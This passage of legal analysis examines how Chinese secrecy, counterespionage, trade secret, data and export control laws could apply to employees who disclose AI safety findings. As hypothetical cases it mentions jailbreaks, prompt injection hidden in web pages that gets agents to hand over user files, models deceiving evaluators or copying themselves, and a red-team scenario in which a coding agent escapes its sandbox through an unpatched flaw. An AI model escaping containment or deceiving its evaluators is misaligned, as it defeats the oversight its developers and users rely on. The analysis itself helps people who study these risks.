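Work secrets can easily fall within this two-part definition. A regulator's internal criteria are unpublished, and rules on work secrets could count as the "relevant provisions" that prevent their publication. Prosecutors would still have to show that the criteria bear on national security and interests. Criteria for blocking instructions for attacking a power network would probably meet that requirement, but criteria for detecting misleading advertisements should not.

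The definition could also cover a private developer's test results. Suppose a company finds that its unreleased model can break into software used by Chinese government agencies. The finding is unpublished, and a foreign intelligence service could use it, so a prosecutor would have a plausible case. The case would be harder to make for a finding that the model gives poor medical advice. Shanghai AI Laboratory already publishes dangerous-capability results for many models, which weakens the argument that every such result is intelligence but does not make a particular company's unpublished result public.

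The word "interests" makes the outer limit hard to identify. Officials might argue that evidence of a falsified safety assessment damages confidence in a strategic Chinese industry. A defence lawyer could answer that the evidence reveals a company's misconduct, and that China has an interest in enforcing its own rules. The interpretation does not list subjects that would settle the dispute, and it has no exception for warnings about danger.

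Article 111 covers only "unlawful" supply, so an employee who publishes a paper after the proper reviews is in a much stronger position than one who sends the same results privately to a foreign contact. But for unclassified intelligence, the article does not specify whose permission makes the supply lawful.

### What the speaker must know

The offence in Article 111 requires intent, which in Chinese criminal law includes knowing that an act will cause harm and accepting that result. A prosecutor therefore need not prove that the speaker wanted to hurt the country. An employee who meant to prevent an AI accident could still have acted intentionally, although a court might consider the motive at sentencing.

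Under Article 5 of the 2001 interpretation, courts convict a person of supplying state secrets if they supply unmarked information abroad and knew, or should have known, that it bears on national security and interests. On a cautious reading, this covers only genuine state secrets that lack a secrecy mark, since the interpretation treats intelligence separately, but the literal wording is wider. "Should have known" also lets a court infer knowledge from a person's job, training or earlier warnings, which is a particular risk for a security researcher.

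The speaker would normally also have to know that the recipient is foreign or acts for a foreign body. Two cases that China's secrecy administration publicised in March 2026 show why this matters. HK01's *保密局查獲中層幹部違規密件帶回家* (2026) reports that a laboratory worker surnamed Kang told a former colleague, Zhou, about a key state project Kang was working on and warned him not to repeat it. Zhou had long provided information services to foreign organisations. Prosecutors were reviewing Kang's case on suspicion of intentionally leaking state secrets, and Zhou's on suspicion of spying out secrets and unlawfully supplying them abroad. Neither had been convicted at that point.

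In the other case, a manager surnamed Zhang took three classified files home and let a relative read them. The relative photographed the files, sent the information abroad, and faced a criminal case for supplying state secrets. The party disciplined Zhang, and he lost his post. Both cases involved state secrets, so they offer little evidence of how prosecutors treat unclassified findings. But they suggest that the authorities distinguish between a person who talks carelessly and one who knowingly passes information to foreigners.

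### Sentences

The 2001 interpretation bases penalties under Article 111 on the secrecy level and number of the secrets, or on the damage done. For intelligence, which has no secrecy level, damage is the main factor.

| What the person supplied | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One or two confidential-level (秘密) secrets, or intelligence that did no serious damage | Up to five years in prison, or a lighter penalty such as short-term detention |
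| One or two secret-level (机密) secrets, three or more confidential-level secrets, or secrets or intelligence that did serious damage | Five to ten years |
| Any top-secret (绝密) material, three or more secret-level secrets, or secrets or intelligence that did especially serious damage | Ten years to life |

The court may also confiscate property. The death penalty is available where the harm is particularly grave and the circumstances are especially vile.

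Sending a single unclassified safety finding would therefore carry a prison sentence of at most five years if it did no serious damage. Damage is hard to predict because the sender cannot control what a foreign government or newspaper does with the information.

Under the interpretation, Article 111 applies to anyone who unlawfully sends state secrets or intelligence to a foreign recipient over the internet. Article 398, the offence of leaking state secrets, applies to anyone who posts state secrets online if the circumstances are serious. The interpretation does not cover posting unclassified intelligence, so an employee who posted an unclassified finding on a Chinese website could argue that Article 111 does not apply. That argument would be weaker if the employee used a foreign website or sent the link to a foreign journalist.

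Article 398 applies only to state secrets, whether or not the recipient is foreign. It punishes intentional and negligent leaks in serious circumstances with up to three years in prison, or three to seven years in especially serious cases. It mainly covers state officials, but courts can also use it to punish other people. An ordinary commercial test result that nobody has classified should fall outside it. For unclassified findings, then, involving a foreigner can turn a workplace dispute into a criminal case.

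### The Counterespionage Law's wider category

The revised Counterespionage Law took effect on 1 July 2023. Before the revision, its provision on obtaining and supplying information covered state secrets and intelligence. The new Article 4 adds "other documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests. The wording does not require the information to be classified, or even unpublished.

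The provision applies when foreign organisations or people carry out, direct or fund the activity, or when someone in China colludes with them. The foreign party need not belong to a spy agency. The provision could cover an engineer who gives model test data to a foreign research institute at its request, if the data bear on national security. It less clearly covers a warning that the engineer sends without any request or agreement, since collusion suggests some cooperation with the recipient.

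The new category widens the administrative offence more clearly than the criminal one. Article 111 of the Criminal Law still refers to state secrets and intelligence, so data that are neither should not support a conviction under it. But the Ministry of State Security can investigate suspected espionage, and if the conduct is not a crime, the authorities can warn an individual or detain them for up to 15 days. They can also impose a fine of up to 50,000 yuan, or more if the illegal gains exceed that sum.

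When investigators request an appraisal under the revised law, the secrecy administration can also decide whether the information was intelligence. It could therefore deem a finding intelligence even if an internal lawyer had advised that the finding was unclassified.

Article 110 of the Criminal Law creates a separate offence of espionage for people who join a spy organisation or accept tasks from it or its agents. The usual sentence is ten years to life, with three to ten years in less serious cases. A safety researcher who contacts a genuine foreign newspaper does not commit espionage under this article, but one whose contact turned out to be an intelligence officer could have trouble proving they did not know.

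### Capvision

Chinese authorities were using existing rules against business information services before the revised Counterespionage Law took effect. Capvision, a consultancy headquartered in Shanghai and New York, arranged paid conversations between clients and industry specialists. In May 2023, Chinese state television reported that state security officers had searched several of its offices.

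According to press accounts of the broadcast, investigators said that foreign clients had used consultancies to obtain state secrets and intelligence in sensitive fields, including the defence industry. They accused Capvision of neglecting its duty to guard against espionage. The broadcast said that foreign companies had paid Capvision over 70 million dollars in more than 2,000 payments between 2017 and 2020. It also said that a court had sentenced a senior researcher at a state-owned company, surnamed Han, to six years for supplying secrets and intelligence through consultations. Capvision promised to comply with national security requirements.

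The public account comes mainly from the authorities, and outsiders can hardly check what Han disclosed or how much of it was classified. It still shows that officials treat a paid conversation as supplying intelligence, even if no one hands over a document. AI engineers also receive invitations to paid expert calls, where answering an apparently general question about a competitor's training methods or a laboratory's tests can reveal unpublished information.

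Han's case is less useful for predicting what would happen to an employee of a private AI company who reported a safety finding, because Han worked for a state-owned company and the clients paid for what he knew. An employee of a private company who took no money and described only a dangerous test result would have a stronger defense. But Article 111 does not require payment, and the employee would still have to show that the result was not intelligence or that supplying it was lawful.

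### Chinese citizens abroad

These offences also apply to Chinese citizens abroad. Article 7 of the Criminal Law covers crimes that citizens commit outside China, although the authorities may choose not to pursue an offence with a maximum sentence of three years or less. Supplying intelligence carries a higher maximum, even in its least serious form. A Chinese researcher in London could therefore face prosecution in China for giving a British journalist unpublished test results from a former employer in Hangzhou, if the results were intelligence.

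If a former citizen has taken another nationality, Article 8 lets China apply its criminal law to crimes they commit against it abroad only if the minimum sentence is at least three years and the act is also punishable where it took place. The least serious form of supplying intelligence has no three-year minimum, and few countries would punish somebody on national security grounds for revealing a Chinese company's safety problem. These limits do not apply if either the conduct or its result occurred in China, because Article 6 then treats the offence as committed there. Copying the files in Hangzhou before leaving could therefore bring the case within China's ordinary jurisdiction.

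China could usually carry out a sentence only if the person returned or another country handed them over. Since 2018, however, the Criminal Procedure Law has allowed courts to try suspects while they are abroad for serious crimes against national security, if the case needs a prompt trial and the Supreme People's Procuratorate approves. Article 111 is in the Criminal Law's chapter on crimes against national security. China can also try someone who has already been tried abroad, although the court may reduce or waive the penalty if they were punished there.

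## Trade secrets, protected data and security vulnerabilities

A safety finding that is neither a state secret nor intelligence may still fall under three other sets of rules. Trade secret law protects a company's confidential know-how, data law limits where sensitive data can be sent, and 2021 rules control the release of information about software flaws.

### When a test result is a trade secret

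Article 10 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, *中华人民共和国反不正当竞争法*, defines a trade secret as commercial information, including technical information, that the public does not know, that has commercial value, and that its holder has taken appropriate measures to keep confidential. The current version of the law took effect on 15 October 2025.

The State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees enforcement of the law, explains each condition in its trade secret rules, *商业秘密保护规定*, in force since June 2026. Under these rules, algorithms, data and code count as technical information, and even data from failed experiments can have commercial value. Appropriate measures include confidentiality agreements, staff training and limits on access.

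Most of a developer's internal test material probably qualifies as a trade secret. For example, a transcript of an unreleased model correcting a pathogen protocol is unpublished, and it could save a competitor the work of finding the same weakness. The bare conclusion that the model is dangerous is harder to classify. The company may want to hide it, but under the rules, the value of information depends on how it benefits its holder, such as by shortening research or improving the holder's reputation.

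An employee could argue that an embarrassing conclusion brings no such benefit. But in a civil case, once the company shows initial evidence that it protected the information and that someone infringed its rights, Article 39 of the law requires the accused to prove that the information was not a trade secret.

Under the 2026 rules, an employee who moves trade secrets to a personal email account, cloud drive or device without authorisation has obtained them improperly, which is infringement even if no one else sees them. A journalist who publishes trade secrets also infringes if they knew, or should have known, that the source had broken a duty. Showing the material to the company's own managers is not disclosure, because the rules define disclosure as leaking a secret to a third party or making it public. Independent discovery is generally allowed, so an outsider who tests a public model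 may publish a result that the developer's staff must keep confidential.

Market regulators can fine an infringer 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million yuan in serious cases. The company can also sue for its losses. If nobody can establish the losses or the infringer's gains, a court may award up to 5 million yuan.

### Confidentiality contracts

The Labour Contract Law lets employers write confidentiality duties into employment contracts for trade secrets and other confidential matters related to intellectual property. Even without such a clause, the 2026 rules recognise a confidentiality duty based on company policy or good faith, and it can continue after the employee leaves.

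Officials encourage AI companies to use these tools. In November 2024, Shanghai's market regulators published a trade secret guide for the industry, *人工智能行业企业商业秘密保护指南*, which covers staff management as well as technical safeguards.

A company can dismiss an employee who seriously breaches its rules, and it can claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of confidentiality. It generally cannot enforce a fixed contractual penalty for breaching confidentiality, because the Labour Contract Law allows penalties against employees only in agreements on training and non-competition. A non-compete clause can bar senior staff and others with confidentiality duties from working for rival companies for up to two years, in return for monthly pay.

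### The two criminal offences

Article 219 of the Criminal Law punishes trade secret infringement with up to three years in prison in serious cases and three to ten years in especially serious ones. A 2025 interpretation by China's top court and procuratorate treats a loss of 300,000 yuan as serious. The developer of a leading model could easily claim a larger loss if its unreleased code became public, but it would be harder to prove that a one-line warning caused such a loss.

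Article 219-1, in force since March 2021, makes it a separate crime to steal, spy out, buy or unlawfully supply trade secrets for an institution, organisation or person outside China. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or at least five years in serious circumstances. The basic offence does not require a minimum loss or a link to national security. An employee who sends a foreign newspaper an unpublished test report could therefore face prosecution even if the report is not "intelligence" under Article 111.

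### Reporting wrongdoing to the authorities

Chinese trade secret law makes some allowance for whistleblowers. Under Article 15 of the 2026 rules, a person who lawfully discloses a trade secret to a state organ, a statutory body with administrative functions, or their staff generally does not infringe if the purpose is to expose illegal acts or protect national security or the public interest.

The public-interest ground is particularly useful for AI safety because it does not require the company to have broken a law. It could cover a report that a developer is about to release a dangerous model, even if the release would be lawful. But the exception does not cover disclosures to journalists, foreign regulators or the public. A state laboratory that tests models would probably qualify as a recipient only if the law gives it administrative functions.

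Earlier drafts gave employees more protection. The regulator's 2020 draft excused employees who had to disclose a trade secret for reasons such as public health or public safety, and did not limit disclosure to official recipients. It also required companies' confidentiality contracts to include immunity for reporting and a ban on retaliation. The April 2025 draft narrowed the exception to disclosures to state bodies and dropped the contract requirement. It still denied protection to trade secrets that broke the law and harmed the public interest, which might have helped an employee expose a falsified assessment. The final rules omit that provision as well.

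The exception also has limited legal force. China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026) notes that the document is a set of ministry-level rules, though many commentators have wrongly called it "regulations". It should guide the market regulators who impose fines, but it cannot amend the Criminal Law, and Article 219 of that law contains no matching exception. A defence lawyer could argue that conduct the regulator does not regard as infringement should not be a crime. However, the word "generally" in the exception leaves room for disagreement about whether the conduct is infringement. The rules also do not expressly prevent an employer from dismissing the person who made the report.

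The Criminal Law's general defence of necessity might protect a wider disclosure, but only if nothing else could have averted a danger already under way. Disclosing a test result for an unreleased model would seldom meet that condition, especially if the employee could have told a regulator.

### How data become important or core data

The Data Security Law of 2021 protects data according to the harm their misuse could cause. It defines core data as data concerning national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests.

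The law does not define important data, but the State Council's network data regulations, *网络数据安全管理条例*, in force since January 2025, do. Important data come from particular fields, groups or regions, or reach a certain precision and scale, and their leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety.

A national coordination body oversees the lists of important data, while regions and ministries draw up detailed lists for their own areas. The industry ministry, for example, compiles a list of important and core data in its sectors and submits it to the national body. Companies must identify and declare data that may qualify as important. If the authorities confirm that data are important, they must tell the company or publish the decision.

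A 2024 national standard, GB/T 43697, treats core data as important data with enough coverage, precision, scale or depth that misuse could directly affect political security. Under its guidance, data affecting only one organisation or individual are not normally important data, so a commercial model's test scores are probably neither important nor core data. A training set built from detailed maps or the medical records of millions of people is much more likely to qualify. The catalogue entries proposed in October 2026 also refer to models trained on important or core data.

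### Sending data abroad

A company must pass a security assessment organised by the CAC before sending important data abroad. If it has followed the rules for identifying such data, and no authority has notified it or publicly announced that its data are important, it does not need an assessment on that ground. The industry ministry's rules also require an assessment before core data go abroad. These procedures are designed for companies, so an employee acting alone could hardly use them to send evidence to a foreign researcher.

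Under the Data Security Law, a company that unlawfully sends important data abroad can be fined up to 10 million yuan, and the people directly responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan. Anyone who breaches the core data rules and endangers national sovereignty, security or development interests can also be fined up to 10 million yuan, and the authorities may prosecute if the conduct is a crime.

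Article 36 imposes a broader restriction. It forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without approval from the competent Chinese authorities, whether or not the data is important or confidential. If an American court requested test logs stored in China, an engineer in Beijing would therefore need approval to provide them, even if they contained nothing sensitive.

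A foreign regulator that can fine AI companies could count as law enforcement under Article 36. A research institute that only tests models probably would not, although the other limits on exporting data would still apply to it. The law defines data as a record of information, so a witness who described a test from memory might fall outside the article, but trade secret law could still cover what they said.

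### Reporting software flaws

In July 2021, the CAC, the industry ministry and the public security ministry issued rules on security vulnerabilities in network products, which include hardware and software. According to the law firm Han Kun, the rules apply to product providers, network operators, and anyone who finds, collects or publishes information about vulnerabilities. They took effect that September, and *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still lists them among China's main cybersecurity rules.

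A provider that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry's platform within two days. It must also fix the flaw promptly and, if the flaw is in another supplier's component, alert that supplier immediately.

Article 6 of China's vulnerability regulations only encourages organisations and individuals to inform the provider, according to the translation in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (Schneier, 2021) overstates the text when it says that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government.

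The authorities may expect more than the text requires. In November 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, to the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, take the case as a sign that researchers must also report flaws they find in other companies' products.

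According to Cary and Del Rosso, the industry ministry shares vulnerability reports with the police and the national computer emergency centre, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security. An engineer who reports a flaw to get it fixed may therefore also be helping state hackers exploit it.

People must normally wait until a product's provider has a fix before publishing information about a flaw. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess the case with the provider and report to the industry and public security ministries. They may not release tools designed to exploit a flaw for attacks, or deliberately exaggerate its severity. They may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the provider. A Chinese researcher can therefore report an unpublished flaw to the foreign company whose software contains it, but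 not to a foreign university.

There is little evidence that Chinese researchers have stopped giving such warnings because of the rules. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) found that the monthly number of Microsoft flaws credited to Chinese organisations fell from 59 to 11 in mid-2020, about the time the proposed rules became known. It attributed most of the fall to American trade restrictions on the security company Qihoo 360, and found no significant change linked to the rules in Apple or VMware data.

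### Jailbreaks and dangerous behaviour

A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that makes a model ignore its safety restrictions. No Chinese regulator appears to have stated publicly whether a developer must report one within two days.

The 2021 rules do not define "flaw", but GB/T 28458, a national standard for describing vulnerabilities, uses the term for a defect or weak point that somebody could exploit. A jailbreak fits that wording well. The main objection to treating jailbreaks as flaws is practical, because the reporting system assumes that a particular version of a product has an identifiable defect that the provider can fix, whereas small changes in wording can turn one jailbreak into hundreds. The harm from a jailbreak may also come entirely from the text the model produces, without anyone gaining access to a computer system.

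The argument for applying the rules is strongest when the attack resembles ordinary hacking, such as hiding instructions in a web page that make an AI agent hand over a user's files. A jailbreak that only produces instructions for making a toxin is a doubtful case. A model's tendency to deceive its evaluators or copy itself is probably not a security vulnerability, because it can occur without anyone exploiting a weakness. But if the model escapes its test environment through a defect in other software, that defect is a vulnerability even if the tendency to escape is not.

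Given this uncertainty, an employee would be safer treating a working, unpublished jailbreak for a live product as covered, particularly before sending it abroad.

### A red-team log

Suppose staff at a developer in Hangzhou attack their own unreleased coding agent to find its weaknesses, an exercise known as red-teaming. They replay 2,000 real customer conversations to it, some of which contain names and phone numbers. The agent escapes its test environment through an unpatched flaw in a foreign company's database software. The log records the prompts, the conversations and the commands that exploited the flaw. An engineer believes managers are ignoring the result.

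The log is probably a trade secret, since it is unpublished, useful to competitors and kept on a restricted system. Copying it to a personal drive without permission would already infringe the company's rights. The engineer could rely on Article 15 when reporting to the CAC, but not when sending the log to a journalist. If the journalist worked for a foreign newspaper, Article 219-1 would also be relevant.

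The conversations are unlikely to be important data if they come from ordinary customers and no authority has designated them. That could change if the customers were power companies discussing their control systems. The names and phone numbers are personal information either way. Illegally supplying personal information is a crime in serious circumstances, and fifty items can be enough for the most sensitive types, which include the content of communications. It is unclear whether a chat with an AI system counts as a communication. Removing the personal details would solve the personal information problem, but the engineer would still need approval to give the log to a foreign court.

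The database flaw falls under the 2021 rules whatever regulators decide about jailbreaks. If the database is part of the developer's own product, the developer must alert the foreign supplier and report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days. If the developer only uses the database internally, the duty to report is less clear, but the Log4j case suggests it should report anyway. The vulnerability rules would allow the engineer to warn the supplier directly, but not to send the unpublished details to a foreign safety institute. The employer could still object to the engineer warning the supplier because the details were confidential.

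A one-page report that the agent had escaped its test environment would avoid most of these problems if it left out the conversations, the commands and the name of the database. The engineer could take it to the CAC, which could then ask the company for the full log. Sending the report abroad would still be risky, because the company could claim that the result itself was a trade secret.

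## When sharing information counts as an export under the Export Control Law

Under China's Export Control Law, which the legislature passed on 17 October 2020, a conversation can count as an export, but only if the information shared is a controlled item. Most safety findings about AI models probably are not controlled items.

### Who gives what to whom

Article 2 of the law covers dual-use items, military products, nuclear items, and other goods, technologies and services related to national security or to duties such as non-proliferation. It counts a controlled item as exported when someone moves it out of China or when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides it to a foreign organisation or individual.

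Freshfields' *China publishes Export Control Law and establishes a unified export control regime* (2020) interprets the rule on moving items out of China as covering electronic transfers. On that reading, uploading a controlled file from China to a server in Singapore would be an export. Emailing it from Shenzhen to Hong Kong would be too, because the State Council's 2024 regulations on dual-use items treat Hong Kong as outside China, according to a translator's note in CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026).

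Whether technology has been provided to a foreigner depends on the recipient's nationality, wherever the exchange takes place. A Chinese engineer who explains controlled technology to an American colleague over lunch in Beijing has provided it to a foreigner, as has one who emails it to a Canadian while on holiday in Thailand. Explaining it to a Chinese colleague in Beijing would not be an export. Freshfields warns multinationals that transfers from their Chinese employees to their non-Chinese employees may count as exports.

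Morrison Foerster suggests a narrower reading, in which a handover inside China may count as an export if ownership passes to a foreign party. A conversation would then rarely be an export, because explaining something does not transfer ownership of it. But Article 2 uses the ordinary verb "provide" (*tigong*) and does not mention ownership. The explanatory notes to the dual-use control list, published on gov.cn, include technical guidance, training, consulting and passing on knowledge as ways to supply technology.

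MOFCOM seems to take the broader view. Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* describes a June 2026 announcement that invites reports of illegal technology transfers, including those made through exchanges, employment and consultancy. The announcement covers only strategic minerals, but it would be odd for the ministry to define transfer much more narrowly for other technology.

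A transfer can count as an export even if nobody pays for the item. The 2024 regulations include transfers through donation, exhibition, cooperation and assistance, so an engineer who helped a foreign safety institute for free could be exporting.

### Which items are controlled

An item can be controlled because it is on a published list or because MOFCOM has placed it under temporary control. The current dual-use list dates from November 2024 and merged older nuclear, missile, biological and chemical lists with more than ten separate announcements. A MOFCOM spokesperson, quoted by the Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC, said the list contained only about 700 items, all of them already controlled.

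MOFCOM can impose temporary controls on unlisted goods, technologies and services with the approval of the State Council and, in some cases, the Central Military Commission. Each control lasts at most two years, and the 2024 regulations allow two extensions, for a maximum of six years. After that, MOFCOM must either end the control or add the item to the list.

The authorities must publish the export control list and announce temporary controls, so an engineer can look them up, which is not always possible with the catalogues of state secrets.

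### The duty that covers unlisted items

Article 12 contains what is usually called a catch-all rule. An exporter also needs a licence for an unlisted item if it knows, should know, or has been notified by the authorities that the item may endanger national security or interests, help somebody make or use weapons of mass destruction, or be used for terrorism.

A safety finding can trigger this duty. A developer could plausibly say it did not know that an unreleased model could help someone produce a pathogen, until its own testers showed that it could. If the developer then sends the weights to a foreign partner, it arguably needs a licence, even though no list mentions AI models.

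This could help an employee whose company has otherwise broken no rule. Someone who knew about both the test result and an unlicensed transfer would have evidence of a possible violation. Article 31 gives everyone the right to report such a possible violation to the export control authorities.

The "national security or interests" ground is much vaguer than the weapons ground. An official could apply it to almost any advanced model, and the law does not specify how serious or likely the danger must be. But the catch-all applies only if the exporter is sending goods, technology or a service, and a bare warning that a model is dangerous does not fit any of these well.

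### AI and the dual-use list

The list's chapters on computers and information security cover high-performance computers, software for designing missiles, encryption equipment and equipment for breaking encryption. They have no entry for AI models, weights or training methods.

Later additions do not seem to have changed this. MOFCOM and the customs administration also issue an annual licensing catalogue for dual-use items, most recently MOFCOM's *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025). The catalogue grew from about 762 items to about 846, according to China Briefing's *Dual-Use Items & Technology Import/Export License Catalogue* (2026). The additions described there include metals, chemicals and more detailed entries for fibres, along with updated customs codes for drones.

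The entries on the control list closest to AI concern drones. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) reports that from 18 November 2026, exporters need a licence for autopilots specially designed for unmanned aircraft and for some technologies used to develop, produce or operate such aircraft. The Russian newspaper Kommersant mentions autonomous flight technology among the controlled items. An engineer who finds a fault in a long-range drone's flight software therefore has more reason to check the list before sharing details than one who tests chatbots.

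Several software entries apply only to programs "specially designed" or modified for a listed purpose. The notes illustrate special design with a piece of missile equipment that has no other function. A general language model that can write missile simulation code has many other functions, so it should not meet that test.

The list matters to AI staff mainly because of what a model's answers contain. It controls technology for developing, producing or using listed pathogens and toxins, and has a similar entry for certain chemicals. If a model corrects a laboratory protocol for growing a listed virus, the transcript could be controlled technology even though a machine wrote the correction.

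The notes exclude information in the public domain, technology in basic scientific research, and knowledge needed for ordinary patent applications. A transcript that only repeats a textbook should therefore not be controlled, but one in which the model solves a problem that published work has not solved may be. The basic research exclusion would seldom help, because it covers work with essentially no specific practical purpose, and a safety test usually informs a decision about whether to release a product. The public-domain exclusion does not clearly protect the first person to publish something, because it covers technology that is already in open use.

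### Why an employee could hardly get a licence

Under the 2024 regulations, a single licence covers one export to one end user and lasts up to a year. Companies with a working compliance system, a record of exporting the items and fairly stable customers can apply for a general licence, which covers repeated exports for up to three years. For certain routine shipments, such as returning exhibition items to where they came from, the exporter only has to register each export in advance.

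An applicant for a single licence must submit a contract or similar document, a technical description or test report, identity documents for its legal representative and main manager, and proof of who will use the item and for what purpose. MOFCOM has 45 working days to decide. Time spent on expert advice or site checks does not count toward this limit, and the limit does not apply if the case is referred to the State Council.

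An employee acting against the employer's wishes could hardly assemble these papers. Even if the employee got a licence, the recipient would have to promise not to pass the item to anyone else or change its use without MOFCOM's permission. Those terms would prevent a journalist from publishing the material and a foreign safety institute from sharing it with other governments.

### Information about export controls themselves

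Under Article 32, organisations and individuals in China must follow the relevant laws when they give "export control-related information" to parties overseas, and must not provide any that may endanger national security or interests. This applies whether or not the information is itself a controlled item.

The law does not define the phrase, which most naturally covers matters such as licences, end users, and how a company obtains or ships controlled goods. A finding that a developer sent a controlled drone system abroad without a licence clearly concerns these matters, while a finding that a model deceives its evaluators does not. A report on a dangerous model might be a less clear case if it also described how the company had acquired restricted American chips.

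Under Article 38 of the 2024 regulations, Chinese citizens and organisations must tell MOFCOM at once if a foreign government asks for a visit, an on-site inspection or "other matters" related to export controls, and they may not agree without MOFCOM's consent. When the draft appeared in 2022, CISTEC pointed out that the rule would stop Chinese companies from accepting the US Commerce Department's checks on how they use American goods.

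If an American export official asked an engineer in Hangzhou which chips the company had used for training, the engineer would probably have to report the request. A question from a foreign AI safety institute about how the model behaves should fall outside the article, but one about the company's chip supply might not. Agreeing to such a request without permission can bring a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, or 500,000 to 3 million yuan in serious cases.

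Article 32 applies only to people in China, while Article 38 covers Chinese citizens without mentioning where they are. The Export Control Law sets no fine for breaching Article 32. If the breach endangers national security, Article 43 leaves further punishment to other laws, such as those on supplying state secrets or intelligence abroad.

### Penalties

Exporting a controlled item without a licence carries a fine of five to ten times the turnover involved. If the turnover is below 500,000 yuan, or there was none, the fine is 500,000 to 5 million yuan. An exporter that gives the item away therefore still faces a fine of at least 500,000 yuan, or about 74,000 US dollars at the exchange rate CSET gives for April 2026. In serious cases, the authorities can also suspend the exporter's business or revoke its right to export such items.

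It is less clear whether an engineer who leaks a file is an "exporter". Article 2 counts a citizen's act as an export, but the fines in Articles 33 to 35 fall on an "export operator" (*chukou jingyingzhe*) or a licence holder. The National Law Review said in an early analysis that the law's penalties apply only to export operators and those who provide services to them. An engineer who sends one file to a newspaper is not running an export business in the ordinary sense, but export operators can be individuals, and officials might argue that anyone who exports a controlled item has become one.

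Under the 2024 regulations, individuals who incite or help an exporter, importer or end user to evade the rules can also be fined 100,000 to 500,000 yuan, or more if the illegal gains are large. If the authorities punish a company, they can also ban the people directly responsible from export work for five years, or for life if a court convicts them.

The criminal provision, Article 43, is broader than the fines because it does not mention export operators. Its Chinese text, which appears beside an English version in Covington's *PRC Export Control Law* (2020), makes the unlicensed export of a controlled item subject to criminal liability. The article sets no penalty of its own, so prosecutors must find a matching offence in the Criminal Law. The obvious candidates are smuggling offences, which were written for goods and articles and so fit carrying a drive full of files through an airport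 better than a conversation in Beijing.

Article 13 requires officials reviewing a licence application to consider the end user and end use, so they could take a protective purpose into account. That would not help an employee who had not applied for a licence.

### Recipients outside China

Article 44 extends liability to organisations and individuals outside China who break the law's export control rules. It mentions endangering China's national security and interests, and obstructing non-proliferation duties. The Chinese text separates these two harms with only a comma, which the National People's Congress translates as "or". Covington's translation adds "and" in brackets. Requiring both harms would make the article harder to use against a foreign journalist or researcher.

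China would struggle to collect a fine from someone who never went there, but it can put pressure on foreign organisations by restricting trade. MOFCOM can place an importer or end user that may endanger China's national security on a control list, and can then ban it from dealing in the relevant dual-use items. A ban would hurt a foreign university that buys Chinese laboratory equipment more than it would hurt a newspaper.

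The 2024 regulations also let MOFCOM apply its rules when people abroad transfer certain Chinese dual-use items to specified countries or recipients. It can also apply them to foreign products that contain such items or were made with certain Chinese technology. Covington's *China Promulgates New Dual-Use Export Control Regulations* (2024) compares the framework to American rules on foreign products that use US technology. The legislature had removed a similar test from an early draft of the law, which the National Law Review took as a sign of restraint, but the 2024 regulations have made that reading outdated.

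This power could apply to a foreign safety institute that passed on a controlled Chinese file, but it should not apply to one that only passed on a report about an uncontrolled model.

### Applying the test to three disclosures

Suppose testers at a private developer in Hangzhou find that its unreleased language model gives effective help with growing a listed virus. A Chinese engineer on the team is considering telling a foreign safety institute, and could send it a summary, the full evaluation report or the model's weights.

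The summary might read, "Our model gave usable help with growing a dangerous virus, and managers plan to release it." The institute is foreign, so the engineer would be providing information to a foreigner. But the model is not on the dual-use list, and the sentence does not help anyone grow the virus or rebuild the model, so sharing it does not appear to be an export of a controlled item. The engineer could still face trouble under the rules on intelligence and trade secrets.

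The full report needs checking page by page. Scores, a description of the method and the managers' decision are no more controlled than the summary, but the transcripts may contain technology for producing a listed pathogen. If every step is already in public papers, the public-domain exclusion should apply. If the model added a correction that those papers don't contain, the engineer would probably need a licence to send that passage abroad or show it to a foreign colleague, even in the same office. The catch-all supports the same conclusion, since the engineer knows what the passage could help someone do.

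A foreign expert could judge the danger better with the transcript, but the parts that prove the danger are also the most likely to be export-controlled. Removing the protocol steps and keeping the scores would solve most of the export problem but make the evidence somewhat less credible.

The weights are not on the dual-use list either, and the list defines software in terms of programs, which does not clearly cover a file of numerical parameters. But weights could count as technology under the catch-all, and the test result is evidence that they may help someone make a biological weapon. A company that sent them abroad after seeing the result would have a weak case for not applying for a licence. An engineer acting alone could argue that the duty falls only on exporters, but the law is unsettled on this point and relying on that argument would be a serious risk. If the company had already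 published the weights, sending another copy would add little danger, although Article 12 has no express exception for public material.

### Why the technology export catalogue is separate

The Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export is separate from the Export Control Law's lists. Its legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law and State Council regulations on importing and exporting technology, both of which are outside the dual-use regime, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

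The technology catalogue is separate from the dual-use list under the Export Control Law, although many accounts conflate them. When MOFCOM published the dual-use list in 2024, it named the older lists it had merged, and the technology catalogue was not among them. The two are easy to confuse because MOFCOM runs both systems and the annual dual-use licensing catalogue has a similar name to the technology catalogue. When the law passed, Freshfields thought the law's control list might build on existing catalogues, and the National Law Review expected the technology catalogue to serve as a basis for the dual-use list.

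A prosecutor could still argue that a technology in the catalogue is also a controlled item, because Article 4 of the Export Control Law says that control lists can take the form of catalogues, and Article 2 covers "other" technologies related to national security. The argument is weak while the ministries continue to issue the catalogue under different legislation, though they are free to put the same technology on a control list as well.

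Because the dual-use list and the catalogue are separate, the catalogue may prohibit a file's export or require a licence for it even if the dual-use list does not mention AI. Likewise, if MOFCOM tells a company that a technology is not a controlled item under the Export Control Law, the catalogue may still restrict it.

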